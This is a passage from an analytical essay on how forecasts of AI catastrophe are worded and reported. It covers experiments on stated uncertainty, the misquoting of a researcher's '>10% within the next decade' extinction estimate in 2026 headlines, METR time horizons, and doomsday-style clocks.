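Natural frequencies are harder to use for AI than for Prozac, because there is no set of similar worlds in which to count catastrophes. A woman in Athens told researchers studying rain forecasts, "If we had 100 lives, it would rain in 30 of these tomorrow." A forecaster could say something similar about 100 possible futures, but readers might think somebody had counted them. Counting forecasts would be more accurate, since about one in ten of a well-calibrated person's 10% forecasts should come true.

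### Stated uncertainty and trust

Many scientists and officials worry that admitting uncertainty will make people trust them less. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people. Participants read short, news-like texts on subjects such as unemployment, climate change and migration. Some saw only a single figure, while others also saw a range or a sentence saying the figure was uncertain and could be somewhat higher or lower.

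The researchers combined the results of all four experiments. The table gives the change in trust, compared with showing a single figure, in standard deviations:

| What people saw with the figure | Trust in the number | Trust in its source |
|---|---|---|
| A numerical range | −0.15 | −0.03 |
| A sentence saying it was uncertain | −0.55 | −0.21 |

If trust follows a bell curve, a change of −0.15 means that about 56% of the people who saw a single figure trusted the number more than the average person who saw a range did. That share would be 50% if the range had no effect, and it is 71% for the sentence. The range had no significant effect on trust in the source. In the migration experiment, people's attitudes to immigration affected how much they trusted the figures but not how they reacted to the uncertainty, which is mildly encouraging for a subject as divisive as AI.

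The team also ran an experiment on the BBC News website, which showed 1,531 readers an unemployment rate of 3.9%, "an estimated 3.9%", or an estimated 3.9% "(between 3.7% and 4.1%)". Readers who saw the range considered the figure slightly less certain, but they trusted it and the statisticians about as much as other readers did. The word "estimated" alone had no significant effect on how certain the figure seemed, and it will probably have as little effect in front of a date for superintelligence.

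A range works best with a central figure. In one of the online experiments, some people read that unemployment had fallen by 116,000, with a range of 17,000 to 215,000. The range didn't significantly reduce trust in the number, even though it is proportionally as wide as many in AI forecasting. Trust did fall significantly when people were given the range without the central figure.

Those experiments concerned facts about the present or recent past. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) also covered predictions. The researchers first asked 10,519 people in 12 countries about a statistic on COVID-19 patients, then showed 2,309 people in Britain estimates of either current or future deaths. Ranges had little effect on trust for present or future figures, while vague statements of uncertainty could reduce trust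 in both the numbers and their source. But the researchers also cite an earlier study in which people who saw a range for future COVID-19 deaths expressed less trust in scientists than those who saw one number.

An average can also hide opposite reactions. According to the review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, ranges made the source seem honest and competent to 25–49% of participants in several studies, and dishonest or incompetent to 8–20%. In small focus groups on breast cancer screening, a graph with a confidence interval confused less-educated women and lowered their trust in the information.

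The evidence mostly supports giving a range. But official statisticians calculate their ranges from data. The experiments don't show how people would react to a range chosen by judgement, as AI forecasters' ranges usually are, or to a range for their own chance of dying.

### Experiments on AI warnings

Critics of p(doom), such as Shendruk, say that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI is already doing. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this claim in three experiments with 10,800 people. One experiment included British as well as American participants. Participants saw five headlines, with short introductions, about existential risks, immediate harms or benefits of AI, except for a control group, which saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they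 differed in content but not in tone.

The existential headlines increased people's ratings of AI's ability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. In the second experiment, ratings of how much these harms would matter fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, just short of statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests. In the third and largest experiment, they rose by 0.11, which wasn't statistically significant. Participants considered the immediate harms more likely than the existential ones whichever headlines they saw.

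This is good evidence that reading a few headlines about extinction doesn't make people dismiss present harms. It doesn't settle the wider argument about distraction, because a person can rate two dangers as serious without giving anything up, while a legislature or a newspaper has to choose how to spend its time.

Putting a date in a forecast may affect readers less than people expect. In March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang randomly divided 2,440 American adults into four groups. Three groups read an expert forecast of when AI would be able to replace workers in many professions (2026, 2030 or 2060, depending on the group), and the fourth read no forecast. According to the UC Merced abstract of *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), earlier dates generally didn't increase concern about job losses or support for retraining, a universal basic income or limits on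 automation. Taken together, the forecasts made people somewhat more worried about unemployment caused by technology but didn't change which policies they supported.

In an experiment described in UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), only the 2060 forecast significantly increased people's worry about losing jobs. Menon and Zhang suggested that 2060 may have seemed more credible than the nearer dates, but they didn't test this, and people may find early dates more believable after two more years of progress. Each forecast was about jobs and gave a single year without a probability, so the experiment can't show how people would react to "a 10% chance by 2030" or to a warning about extinction.

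In response to public indifference, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people for *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They argue that warnings about jobs, relationships and mental health raise more concern than warnings about extinction. This may be useful advice for a campaign, but a message can move people to act without giving them an accurate idea of how likely something is.

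### The Harvard audience

In March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He talked for about 13 minutes, discussed arguments and objections with the physicist Greg Kestin for 35 minutes, and then took questions. In identical surveys before and after the event, audience members could estimate the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, assuming that companies developed AI largely without outside interference. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that the median estimate rose from 50% to 70%.

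The 20-point rise in the median overstates the change. People chose from seven bands, and the researchers counted each answer as the midpoint of its band, so the median rose 20 points when it moved from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band. A few people crossing a boundary can cause such a jump, as may have happened with the AI Impacts questions about extinction. The mean rose only about six points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 chose the same band both times, 29 chose a higher one and six chose a lower one.

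People who knew little about the subject changed the most:

| Familiarity with the subject | People | Chose a higher band | Chose a lower band | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The remaining participant had heard nothing about the subject before. Only two experts changed their answers, so the fall in that group could easily be due to chance.

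The survey is reasonable evidence that some people in the room gave higher answers after the event. It is weak evidence about the general public, because the audience had chosen to attend a talk with that title, and 93% of the 89 already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The comparison also leaves out half of the roughly 180 people who attended. There was no control group, and Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes an experiment with a better design for measuring persuasion. Its organisers randomly assigned AI experts to read one of three warnings about technology or, for comparison, a news article about AI that didn't mention existential risk.

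Kestin and Soares note that people who raised their estimates also tended to become more confident, and see this as a sign that those people had updated their beliefs. But a persuasive talk can make people more confident whether or not it is right. The survey also had no follow-up weeks later, so it can't show whether the change lasted.

### One warning in three forms

Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will kill at least a tenth of humanity by the end of 2030, and says, "There is a serious possibility that AI will cause a catastrophe in the next few years." In Wark's survey, policy officers most often read "serious possibility" as 70%. Some people would therefore think the risk was seven times as high as the researcher meant, and they might expect the catastrophe within three years or five.

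The researcher could be clearer in at least three ways. Nobody has tested these sentences, so the right-hand column is a guess based on the experiments above.

| Form | Statement | What readers would probably believe |
|---|---|---|
| Word and number | "AI probably won't kill a tenth of humanity by the end of 2030, but I think there is about a 10% chance that it will." | The event, date and rough size of the risk are clear. Some people will remember only "probably won't". |
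| Natural frequency | "I think AI could kill a tenth of humanity by the end of 2030. When I am this unsure about something, I expect it to happen about one time in ten." | The figure is a personal judgement and not a share of researchers. Some people will conclude that the researcher is usually wrong. |
| Range and comparison | "I put the chance that AI kills a tenth of humanity by the end of 2030 at about 10%, and could defend 3% to 30%. About 1.5% of space shuttle flights killed their crews." | The risk is high by the standards of a dangerous activity, and the researcher is unsure of its size. Some people will think that the 10% also comes from accident records. |

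For most audiences, the word and number together are the best choice, with a short addition such as "this is my own judgement". The range is more useful to an official who has to decide how much to spend on precautions. The sentence has to make clear whether 3% to 30% is the chance of a catastrophe or the share of humanity that would die, because some readers won't be able to tell.

The comparison needs the most care. The study that gave college graduates the odds of being killed by lightning suggests that a comparison can change how people think about a risk as well as explain its size. The shuttle figure makes 10% sound alarming, while drawing one marked ticket out of ten sounds harmless, even though its odds are closer to 10%. A fair comparison should also cover a similar period or state the difference. The shuttle figure is for one flight of a week or two, while the researcher's 10% covers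 four years.

All three versions name a year, because "within four years" means a later date to someone who reads the quotation in 2028. The researcher could also test the chosen sentence on a few people outside the field by asking them what might happen, by when, and how likely it is. Kent discovered his board's disagreement about Yugoslavia only because a reader asked what the phrase meant.

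## Writing and checking the headline

Researchers seldom write the headlines that report their words. In September 2026, a sentence about human extinction spread from a social media post to news sites around the world within a day, and writers changed nearly every part of it.

On September 8, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had helped train models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he had resigned. He wrote that the people building AI sincerely believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quoted a reply from Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team. Hubinger said Coxon was correct and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He also wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, which means getting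 it to act as people intend.

NDTV's *Can AI Kill All Humans Within Next Decade?* reports that Hubinger said in a follow-up post that today's Claude models pose low risk. He was worried about superintelligence emerging from AI that improves itself, which he thought was coming faster than expected.

Coxon's post had over 150 million views by the time Fortune (2026) covered it two days later. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". Darren Jones, a former Treasury minister, cited Hubinger and called for an international treaty in a letter to the British prime minister, according to a Sky News story on the website of the radio station Gaydio. Politicians were acting on the sentence within days, so it mattered whether people repeated it correctly.

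### Six ways to change a forecast

A forecast can change in at least six ways before it reaches a headline:

- The horizon moves, so that "within ten years" becomes "by 2030".
- A range or an inequality becomes a single figure, so that "more than 10%" becomes "10%".
- One person becomes "experts" or "researchers".
- A condition disappears, or somebody adds one.
- "Could" becomes "will".
- The outcome grows or shrinks, for instance when "catastrophe" becomes "extinction".

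Several of these happened to Hubinger's sentence. Axios published its story the next day, as did the San Francisco news site SFist with *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026). Amanda Shendruk's critique of p(doom) followed a week later, and The Irish Times then ran a column about pensions, *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026).

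| Version | Chance | Period | Who holds the view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger's post | More than 10% | The next decade | Hubinger |
| Axios, opening line | "Could" | This decade | Three Anthropic researchers |
| Maxwell, headline | 10% | Ten years | An Anthropic researcher |
| Shendruk, own restatement | More than 10% | By 2030 | Anthropic's head of alignment science |
| The Irish Times, headline | 10% | By 2030 | Nobody named |

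### Ten years or four

The year 2030 probably came from Coxon, who gave a date without a probability. Hubinger gave a probability with a later date, and someone reading both posts could easily combine that probability with Coxon's date. Hubinger's statement that Coxon was correct does not show that the probability applied to 2030, because Coxon had written only that AI *could* kill everyone by the end of the decade. A person can agree with that while thinking it very unlikely to happen so soon.

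The shorter period makes the claim stronger. If the risk is the same every year, a 10% chance over ten years is about 1.05% a year. About 4.3 years separated Hubinger's post from the end of 2030, so the chance by then is 1 − 0.9^0.43, or about 4%. The Irish Times column put the odds of humans still existing by 2030 at "almost 90 per cent", but on the same assumption they are nearly 96%.

If the risk is the same every year, a 10% chance by the end of 2030 means a chance of about 22% over ten years. Moving the date therefore made Hubinger sound more than twice as worried as an estimate of 10% over ten years would.

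Hubinger didn't say that the risk was constant, and he probably doesn't think it is. He fears systems that nobody has built yet, which suggests less risk in the first years and more later. In that case even 4% is too high. But "more than 10%" could mean 30%, and a constant risk of 30% over ten years gives about 14% by the end of 2030. He may well believe what the headlines attributed to him, but readers can't tell from his post.

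The word "decade" causes some confusion because it can mean any ten years or the 2020s. The News International's *Anthropic researchers warn 'AI could kill all humans'* (2026) used "within the next decade" in its text and "within the decade" in the summary above it. Many people would take the second phrase to mean by 2030. A writer can avoid this by giving the year, as in "by 2036".

Some editors left the date out of the headline, as in CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. The article's opening sentence, which lamplighter (2026) copied to the forum Drudge Retort, does give a period. A person who saw only the headline could have thought the 10% covered the next year or the rest of history.

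### More than 10%, 10% and above zero

Someone who writes "more than 10%" has set a minimum. Their best estimate might be 11% or 60%. Hubinger had earlier given about 80% for a broader outcome. Maxwell's headline cut "more than", which turned the minimum into an estimate and made Hubinger seem both less worried and more precise than he had been.

Axios wrote in its explainer on how AI might kill everyone that AI researchers had acknowledged a "non-zero chance" of AI killing off humanity in the next decade. This is true, but a one-in-a-billion chance is also non-zero, and Sam Altman had already said that the risk was above zero. The sentence left out the news, which was that the head of a safety team thought the chance was at least one in ten.

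### One man's number

Hubinger wrote "we really do earnestly believe" about the possibility of extinction, but "I personally think" about its probability. The Axios headline attributed the warning to "Anthropic insiders", which was fair for the possibility, because Samuel Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic working on how to supervise advanced AI, had also written that AI could cause extinction or something similarly bad, perhaps in the next few years. But only Hubinger gave a number, and it was his own estimate. NDTV told readers that the figure was not an official Anthropic estimate. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* added that it wasn't a measurement and that plenty of serious researchers put the risk far lower.

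Other writers were less careful about who had said what. The News International's headline referred to "researchers", though the story was about one researcher's estimate, Hubinger's. Briefly's *Shut It Down* wrongly called him a former employee. That mistake affects how people judge his motives, since they may suspect a former employee of holding a grudge and a current one of protecting the share price. TechSpot (2026) attributed to Coxon the remark that senior staff were the most concerned, but Axios quoted Marks as saying it.

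The computer scientist Cal Newport's headline accused Anthropic of having threatened to kill billions of people. It attributed Hubinger's statement to Anthropic and presented it as a threat. Newport was objecting to people who carry on with work they think might end humanity, which is a serious moral complaint. But a threat states what someone intends to do, and Hubinger had described something he hoped to prevent.

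### "Could", "will" and "so sure"

Several headlines gave a "more than 10% chance" that AI "could" kill all humans. Read literally, this is the chance that AI will become *able* to kill everyone, but Hubinger most likely meant the chance that it will do so. "A more than 10% chance that AI kills all humans" is therefore the better paraphrase, even for a cautious writer, though it sounds blunter.

Leaving out the number does far more damage. In October 2026, *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026) reported that Soares had stopped saving for retirement. Soares put the odds that humanity has less than ten years left at "better than even". The next day, the headline on *Top AI Safety Researcher Says He's Stopped Saving for Retirement* (Wilkins, 2026) said he had stopped because he was "So Sure We're All Going to Die". *A former Google engineer is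 so sure AI will destroy humanity* (Esposito) also used "so sure", although the page's own description gives his odds as over 50%.

Soares is pessimistic, but "better than even" still allows a large chance of survival. His decision about his pension doesn't require certainty either. If he saw a 60% chance that nobody would live to collect a pension, each dollar he saved would be worth on average 40% of its usual value to him, and he might reasonably prefer to spend it now. The headline writers inferred his belief from his behaviour even though they had his stated belief.

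### Who dies, and under what conditions

Hubinger stated his outcome unusually clearly. The AI research newsletter Interconnects, whose author considers extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing, credited him with writing "kill all humans" when many people in the field use "existential risk" to mean very different things.

The figures that journalists printed beside his were less clear. Lichtenberg described Geoffrey Hinton's 10% to 20% as the odds of an AI-driven catastrophe, while Axios described the same range as the chance that AI causes human extinction. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". Shendruk defined p(doom) as the probability of extinction and listed Amodei's as 10% to 25% in a table. Things could go really badly without causing extinction, so the table may make Amodei look more worried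 about extinction than he is. It also makes his figure look comparable with Hubinger's.

Hubinger attached no condition to his 10% estimate, but Maxwell summarized it as the risk "without proper safeguards". That condition was natural to assume, because Hubinger's job is to develop safeguards, but it makes the claim much weaker. If the risk were 10% without safeguards, and people had an even chance of developing safeguards that removed it, the overall risk would be 5%. The opposite mistake, dropping a condition, is probably more common. For example, the first lines of a report on Christiano's lecture left out the condition on his coin-flip estimate.

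Hubinger's remark about present models was the easiest part to miss, because it was in a separate post. Maxwell and GDN Online both included it, and GDN Online also noted that Hubinger hadn't explained how AI would kill everyone. Axios reported that nobody was warning of an imminent threat. Without a caveat like these, a reader could think that present chatbots had a one in ten chance of killing them.

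### METR's time horizon in the news

People can misread measurements of AI progress in the same ways they misread forecasts. The best-known example is METR's time horizon, which forecasters have used to estimate when AI will automate coding. In late 2025 METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes. Many people took this to mean that the model could work on its own for almost five hours.

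In a February 2026 MIT Technology Review article headlined *This is the most misunderstood graph in AI*, Grace Huckins described this as a common mistake. The hours measure human work. A model that completes a five-hour task may need only a few minutes, and one that runs all night may achieve very little. A month earlier, Thomas Kwa, one of the METR researchers behind the measure, had made the correction near the top of a post about the measure's limitations. He told Huckins he would like to add "human" wherever versions of the graph mention the time a task takes.

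"Almost five hours" also leaves out the confidence interval and success rate that METR published with it. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The estimate was for a 50% success rate, and at 80% the same model's time horizon was 27 minutes. The 27-minute figure is more useful to an employer who wants to hand over a task without checking the result, though even an 80% success rate would probably be too low.

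METR also clarifies that its tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have answers that a computer can score. The people METR timed were skilled but new to the project, so they worked more like a recent hire than someone who had maintained the same code for years. A headline such as "AI can now do half a day's work" extends the result from well-defined software tasks to work in general.

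A short, accurate version is "The model succeeds about half the time on software tasks that take a human expert five hours." METR bears a little of the blame for the misreading, since "time horizon" sounds like the length of time a model can run. The misreading has done harm by leading some people to conclude that AI could replace a worker for an afternoon, and others, who had watched a model fail at a ten-minute errand, to dismiss the measure as worthless.

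### What studies of news coverage have found

A single headline may be unrepresentative, so larger samples are useful. Brennen, Howard and Nielsen (2018), in *An Industry-Led Debate*, examined 760 articles about AI that six British news outlets published over eight months. Nearly 60% were about companies' products, announcements or initiatives. A third of the people and organisations quoted came from industry, about twice as many as from universities. Companies therefore had a large influence on AI news coverage well before ChatGPT.

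The tone had become more negative by 2023. In *What they're not telling you about ChatGPT*, Roe and Perkins studied 671 British headlines from January to May of that year. According to Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, they found that headlines were often sensational and tended to warn of "impending dangers", and that only 13% concerned positive uses of AI. A Columbia University study from the same spring found that early coverage of generative AI swung between utopia and disaster.

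These studies measure subject and tone, but they don't show how often headlines misstate their sources, because a headline's tone doesn't determine whether it is accurate. To measure that, researchers have to compare the news with the original claim, and the best studies of this kind are about medicine.

In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, Sumner and colleagues (2014) collected 462 press releases on health research from 20 British universities. They compared the releases with the papers they described and with the 668 news stories that resulted. They counted a claim as exaggerated if it was stronger than the one in the paper.

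| Kind of exaggeration | Press releases that contained it | News stories that contained it, if the press release did | News stories that contained it, if the press release didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to change behaviour | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Cause claimed from a correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Conclusion about people from animal research | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Much of the exaggeration that people blame on reporters was therefore already in the universities' press releases. Reporters added some of their own, as the last column shows. The study can't prove that the press releases caused the rest, since a press officer and a reporter may each exaggerate an exciting result independently. But many news stories follow press releases closely, so the releases are the most likely cause.

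The researchers found little evidence that exaggerated press releases got more coverage. Adams and colleagues (2019) followed this up in *Claims of causality in health news*, a randomised trial of 312 press releases. They edited some to match the strength of the evidence or to add a plain warning about what it couldn't show. The edits improved the news only slightly, but showed no sign of reducing coverage. Press officers who fear that a caveat will stop journalists from covering a story are probably mistaken.

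Nobody seems to have done an equally careful study of AI forecasts. One important difference is that a medical reporter can check a press release against a published paper. Hubinger's estimate first appeared in a post of a few sentences with no paper behind it, so his wording served as both paper and press release. If the pattern in medicine holds for AI, researchers can prevent a good share of the errors by writing more carefully.

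### The journalists' case

Editors can fairly answer some of this criticism, most obviously by saying that a headline is short and readers who want the details can read the story. The News International followed its plural headline with an opening sentence that gave the correct chance and period and mentioned only one researcher. But many more people see a headline than open the article, and on social media the headline may be all there is.

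Lack of space also explains less than editors might think. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* went on to include "in the next 10 years" and attribute the claim to one Anthropic safety researcher, as did PinkNews' *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans* (2026). The relevant part of the Tom's Hardware headline is 18 words long, the same length as the Irish Times headline, which got the period wrong. Maxwell would have needed only two more words to keep "more than". A phone notification or print column may have room for only six or seven words. There it may be better to leave out the number, as PBS did in the less informative but accurate *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026).

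A stronger defence is that insiders' fears are news even if nobody can check them. Axios called the warnings vague and "impossible to validate or appraise", but said it was publishing them because members of Congress and officials needed to know what AI's creators believed. The Next Web argued that the number was newsworthy because of who had said it, whether or not it was correct. This is a sound reason to report what Hubinger said, and to report it exactly, because the story is wrong if it misstates what he believes.

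Journalists also know which stories attract readers. The Freethink article cites a Guardian writer who said in 2023 that a piece on the worst cases for AI had drawn five times as many readers as one on the best cases. Ryan Heath, then at Axios, told its author that he wasn't surprised that negative scenarios get more clicks, but also that congratulating a company holds nobody to account. Wanting clicks and wanting to hold companies to account both lead to alarming stories, but only the desire for clicks gives anyone a reason to print "10% by 2030" when the source's timeframe was ten years.

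Freethink wants reporters to explain who is giving the warning, which ideas shaped it and who pays for their work. The article's author attacks effective altruism and the rationalist community around LessWrong, and blames both movements for the panic. Knowing a source's ideas and funding helps readers judge their motives, but it wouldn't have corrected any of the errors in the September headlines, which came from misreading a sentence that anybody could look up.

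### What researchers and companies contributed

Hubinger's post was clear by the standards of the field, but it made some mistakes likely. He switched from "we" to "I" from one sentence to the next. He used the symbol ">", which is easy to drop. He put the reassurance about present models in a second post, so screenshots of the first left it out. A version harder to misquote might have read: "Today's models are low-risk. But my own guess, which isn't Anthropic's, is that there is a more than 10% chance that future AI kills everyone by 2036."

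Coxon planned some of his publicity. Interconnects reported that he had arranged an exclusive story with the Wall Street Journal before he posted, and suspected that he had asked advocacy groups to spread the word. It called this normal practice and considered Coxon sincere, and nobody involved seems to have expected the post to spread so widely. PinkNews quoted the computer scientist Wendy Hall, who advises the UN on AI, suggesting that some of the messaging could be "PR and marketing" by companies about to sell shares. Coxon answered in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic equity vested and had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. This is a persuasive defense of Coxon, but it doesn't apply to Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic.

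Anthropic hadn't responded to the resignation when The Next Web published its story. A single line saying whether the company had its own estimate would have made it harder to present Hubinger's number as Anthropic's.

The size of the audience then became part of the story. Lichtenberg compared Coxon's 100 million views with 6.1 million for Jan Leike's similar resignation from OpenAI in May 2024 and about a million for Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026. He thought the public was more willing to listen because it had turned against data centres. He also described what the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible each time people hear it, regardless of the evidence. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one. A reader who treats fifty headlines about Hubinger's estimate as fifty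 separate estimates will become far too confident in it.

### Checking a real headline

On September 10, the website Auton AI News published *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon* (Chen, 2026). The article's first sentence correctly reports Hubinger's estimate, so readers can check the headline against it.

| Question to ask | Chen's headline | What the posts support |
|---|---|---|
| Whose estimate is it? | Jacob Coxon's | Evan Hubinger's. Coxon gave no number in the posts quoted. |
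| Is the figure a point, a range or a minimum? | A point, 10% | A minimum, "more than 10%" |
| By when? | 2030 | Ten years from September 2026 |
| What happens? | AI "kills us" | AI kills all humans |
| Is there a condition? | None | None |
| Is it a measurement or a judgement? | Unclear | A personal judgement |
| Which systems does it concern? | "AI" | Future superintelligence. Hubinger rates present models low-risk. |

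The headline gets the person, figure and date wrong. "Kills" is fine, because the 10% already expresses the doubt. A corrected version would be "More than 10% chance AI kills everyone by 2036, says Anthropic safety researcher", which is three words longer than the original. The opening sentence could add that this is his personal judgement and that he is worried about future systems, not the ones people use today.

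## Dated scenarios, countdowns and flat warnings

Chen's headline misstated a forecast by accident. Others deliberately leave out the uncertainty because they think a clock face, a blunt sentence or a year in a title will reach readers who ignore percentages. These formats often do get attention, but they give readers less to check.

### Two clocks

The Doomsday Clock belongs to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a magazine that Albert Einstein, Robert Oppenheimer and other scientists founded in 1945. Midnight stands for a global catastrophe caused by human technology. Once a year, a board of specialists in nuclear risk, climate change and disruptive technologies sets the hands after consulting sponsors who include eight Nobel laureates. According to UChicago News' *Doomsday Clock ticks down to 85 seconds to midnight in 2026* (2026), the board moved the hands forward four seconds on January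 27, to 85 seconds before midnight, the closest they have ever been.

AI was only part of the reason for the Doomsday Clock's setting. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026), the board wrote more about nuclear weapons and the climate. On AI, it mentioned the design of new pathogens, military use and misinformation. Readers can therefore learn almost nothing about superintelligence from the setting.

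The seconds on the Doomsday Clock don't measure time or probability. In an FAQ that the website Transcend reposted, the Bulletin calls the clock "not a forecasting tool" and says its board studies past events and existing trends. The starting point was arbitrary. Martyl Langsdorf, the artist who drew the first clock in 1947, put the hands at seven minutes to midnight because it looked good to her eye.

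The board can also move the hands back, as it did in 1963, from seven minutes before midnight to 12 minutes. According to AP's *'Doomsday Clock' moves closer to midnight* (2026), they stood at 17 minutes at the end of the Cold War, which is 12 times as far from midnight as they are now. Nobody at the Bulletin claims that catastrophe has become 12 times as likely since then, or expects it in 21 years, when the hands would reach midnight if they moved four seconds closer every year. Readers can infer from the direction of a move whether a group of experts thinks things got better or worse, but they can learn very little from its size.

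IMD, a business school in Switzerland, adapted the idea to AI. Its staff track how well AI reasons, how far it acts without people, how much it can do in the physical world, and how it is regulated. According to IMD's *AI Safety Clock*, they combine expert opinion with a dashboard that follows more than 1,000 websites and 3,470 news feeds. The dashboard is proprietary, so outsiders can't repeat the calculation.

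| | Doomsday Clock | AI Safety Clock |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of midnight | Global catastrophe | The point at which uncontrolled AGI could do significant harm |
| First reading | 7 minutes, in 1947 | 29 minutes, in September 2024 |
| Latest reading | 85 seconds, in January 2026 | 18 minutes, in March 2026 |

The two readings aren't comparable, because they count down to different events on scales that different people invented. The AI Safety Clock's past pace is also a poor guide to its later pace. IMD (2025) reported that the clock had advanced nine minutes in its first year, including a record jump of four minutes. IMD (2026) then moved it only two minutes for the following six months, while describing the release of new models as "relentless". Extending the first year's pace would put midnight in March 2028, and extending the later pace would put it in September 2030. IMD says it isn't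 forecasting a date, and compares predicting uncontrolled AGI to betting on a lottery that may not have a ticket.

Bureau of AI, a website that sells governance services, converts its index score into a date. *The AI Overlord Index, November 2026* (2026) put the score at 40.5 out of 100 and the "projected end of human control" in December 2031. The score had risen that month, but the date moved a month later because the recent rise was slower than before. If the end of control means a score of 100, the date assumes a rise of nearly one point every month for five years. A reader who sees only "December 2031" will probably think the date is based on much more knowledge than this.

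Clocks attract attention. Scientific American's sceptical column *It's Doomsday Clock Time Again* observed that most people never think about the Bulletin but that every tick of its clock makes headlines around the world. A clock also suggests that people can still act. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, used it that way after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. *There is still time to reset the AI Doomsday Clock* (Tang, 2026) called for international cooperation on the pace of AI development. It quoted both Coxon's "end of the decade" and Evan Hubinger's ten-year figure, and kept them distinct.

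### A warning with a condition and no date

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares put their forecast in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, and Soares runs it. Their full claim is that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence with methods and understanding much like today's. They argue that developers cannot choose exactly which goals an AI will have after training, that a superintelligence would pursue whatever goals it had, and that people would lose the resulting contest.

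They refuse to say when superintelligence will be built. They think the outcome of building it is easy to predict but the date is hard. They compare this to an ice cube in hot water, which anyone can predict will melt, though nobody can predict where each molecule will end up. Yudkowsky had already argued in a 2017 essay, *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, that even the people closest to an invention misjudge its timing. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was 50 years away, and two years later they flew.

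Soares defended the blunt tone in a June 2025 essay, *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*. He thinks speakers who mention extinction apologetically teach listeners to find it embarrassing. In his experience, officials responded better to people who stated the danger plainly, as a sensible concern. This is weak evidence about what works in general, because it comes from one campaigner's own conversations. He also makes a moral argument, independent of what works, that people should say what they believe.

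Some reviewers who take AI risk seriously thought the book claimed too much. Clara Collier objected in Asterisk magazine that the argument depends on AI leaping suddenly from manageable to unstoppable, and that the authors hardly defend this. The philosopher William MacAskill agreed, and complained that they treat an AI with slightly wrong goals as certain to be catastrophic. If AI improves gradually, developers may be able to learn from the failures of weaker systems. That possibility is a good reason to doubt that "everyone dies" is an easy prediction, though it doesn't make superintelligence safe.

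The title also doesn't show how sure its authors are. In the earlier reply to Joe Carlsmith, Soares gave a combined chance of about 90% that safe systems would be much harder to build and that unsafe ones would overpower humanity. He may have become more certain since, but "everyone dies" expresses no uncertainty. A reader whose own estimate is 80% can't tell whether the authors would consider that a serious disagreement or a minor one.

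Because the claim has no date, the passage of time can't refute it. It would be refuted only if somebody built superintelligence with something like present methods and people survived. An official who fully accepts the claim still doesn't know whether to act this year or in 2040, and has to get an estimate of the timing from another forecaster.

### "Will Happen in 2027 After All"

The AI Futures Project's update of November 10, 2026 is headed "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". "After all" refers to *AI 2027*, the scenario the group had published 19 months earlier. The forecast itself is more complicated than the heading.

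| | Heading | Text |
|---|---|---|
| What happens | "The intelligence explosion" | AI makes human AI researchers unnecessary, and later AI can do all white-collar work |
| How likely it is | "Looks like" it "will happen" | "Likely" for the first, 35% to 65% for the second |
| By when | 2027 | During 2027 for the first, before 2028 for the second |
| Condition | None | Nobody deliberately slows development by much |

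The heading is a fair summary if the "intelligence explosion" starts when AI takes over AI research. If the term instead means AI that can do all white-collar work, "Probably Won't Happen in 2027" would be just as accurate for a forecaster at the bottom of the range.

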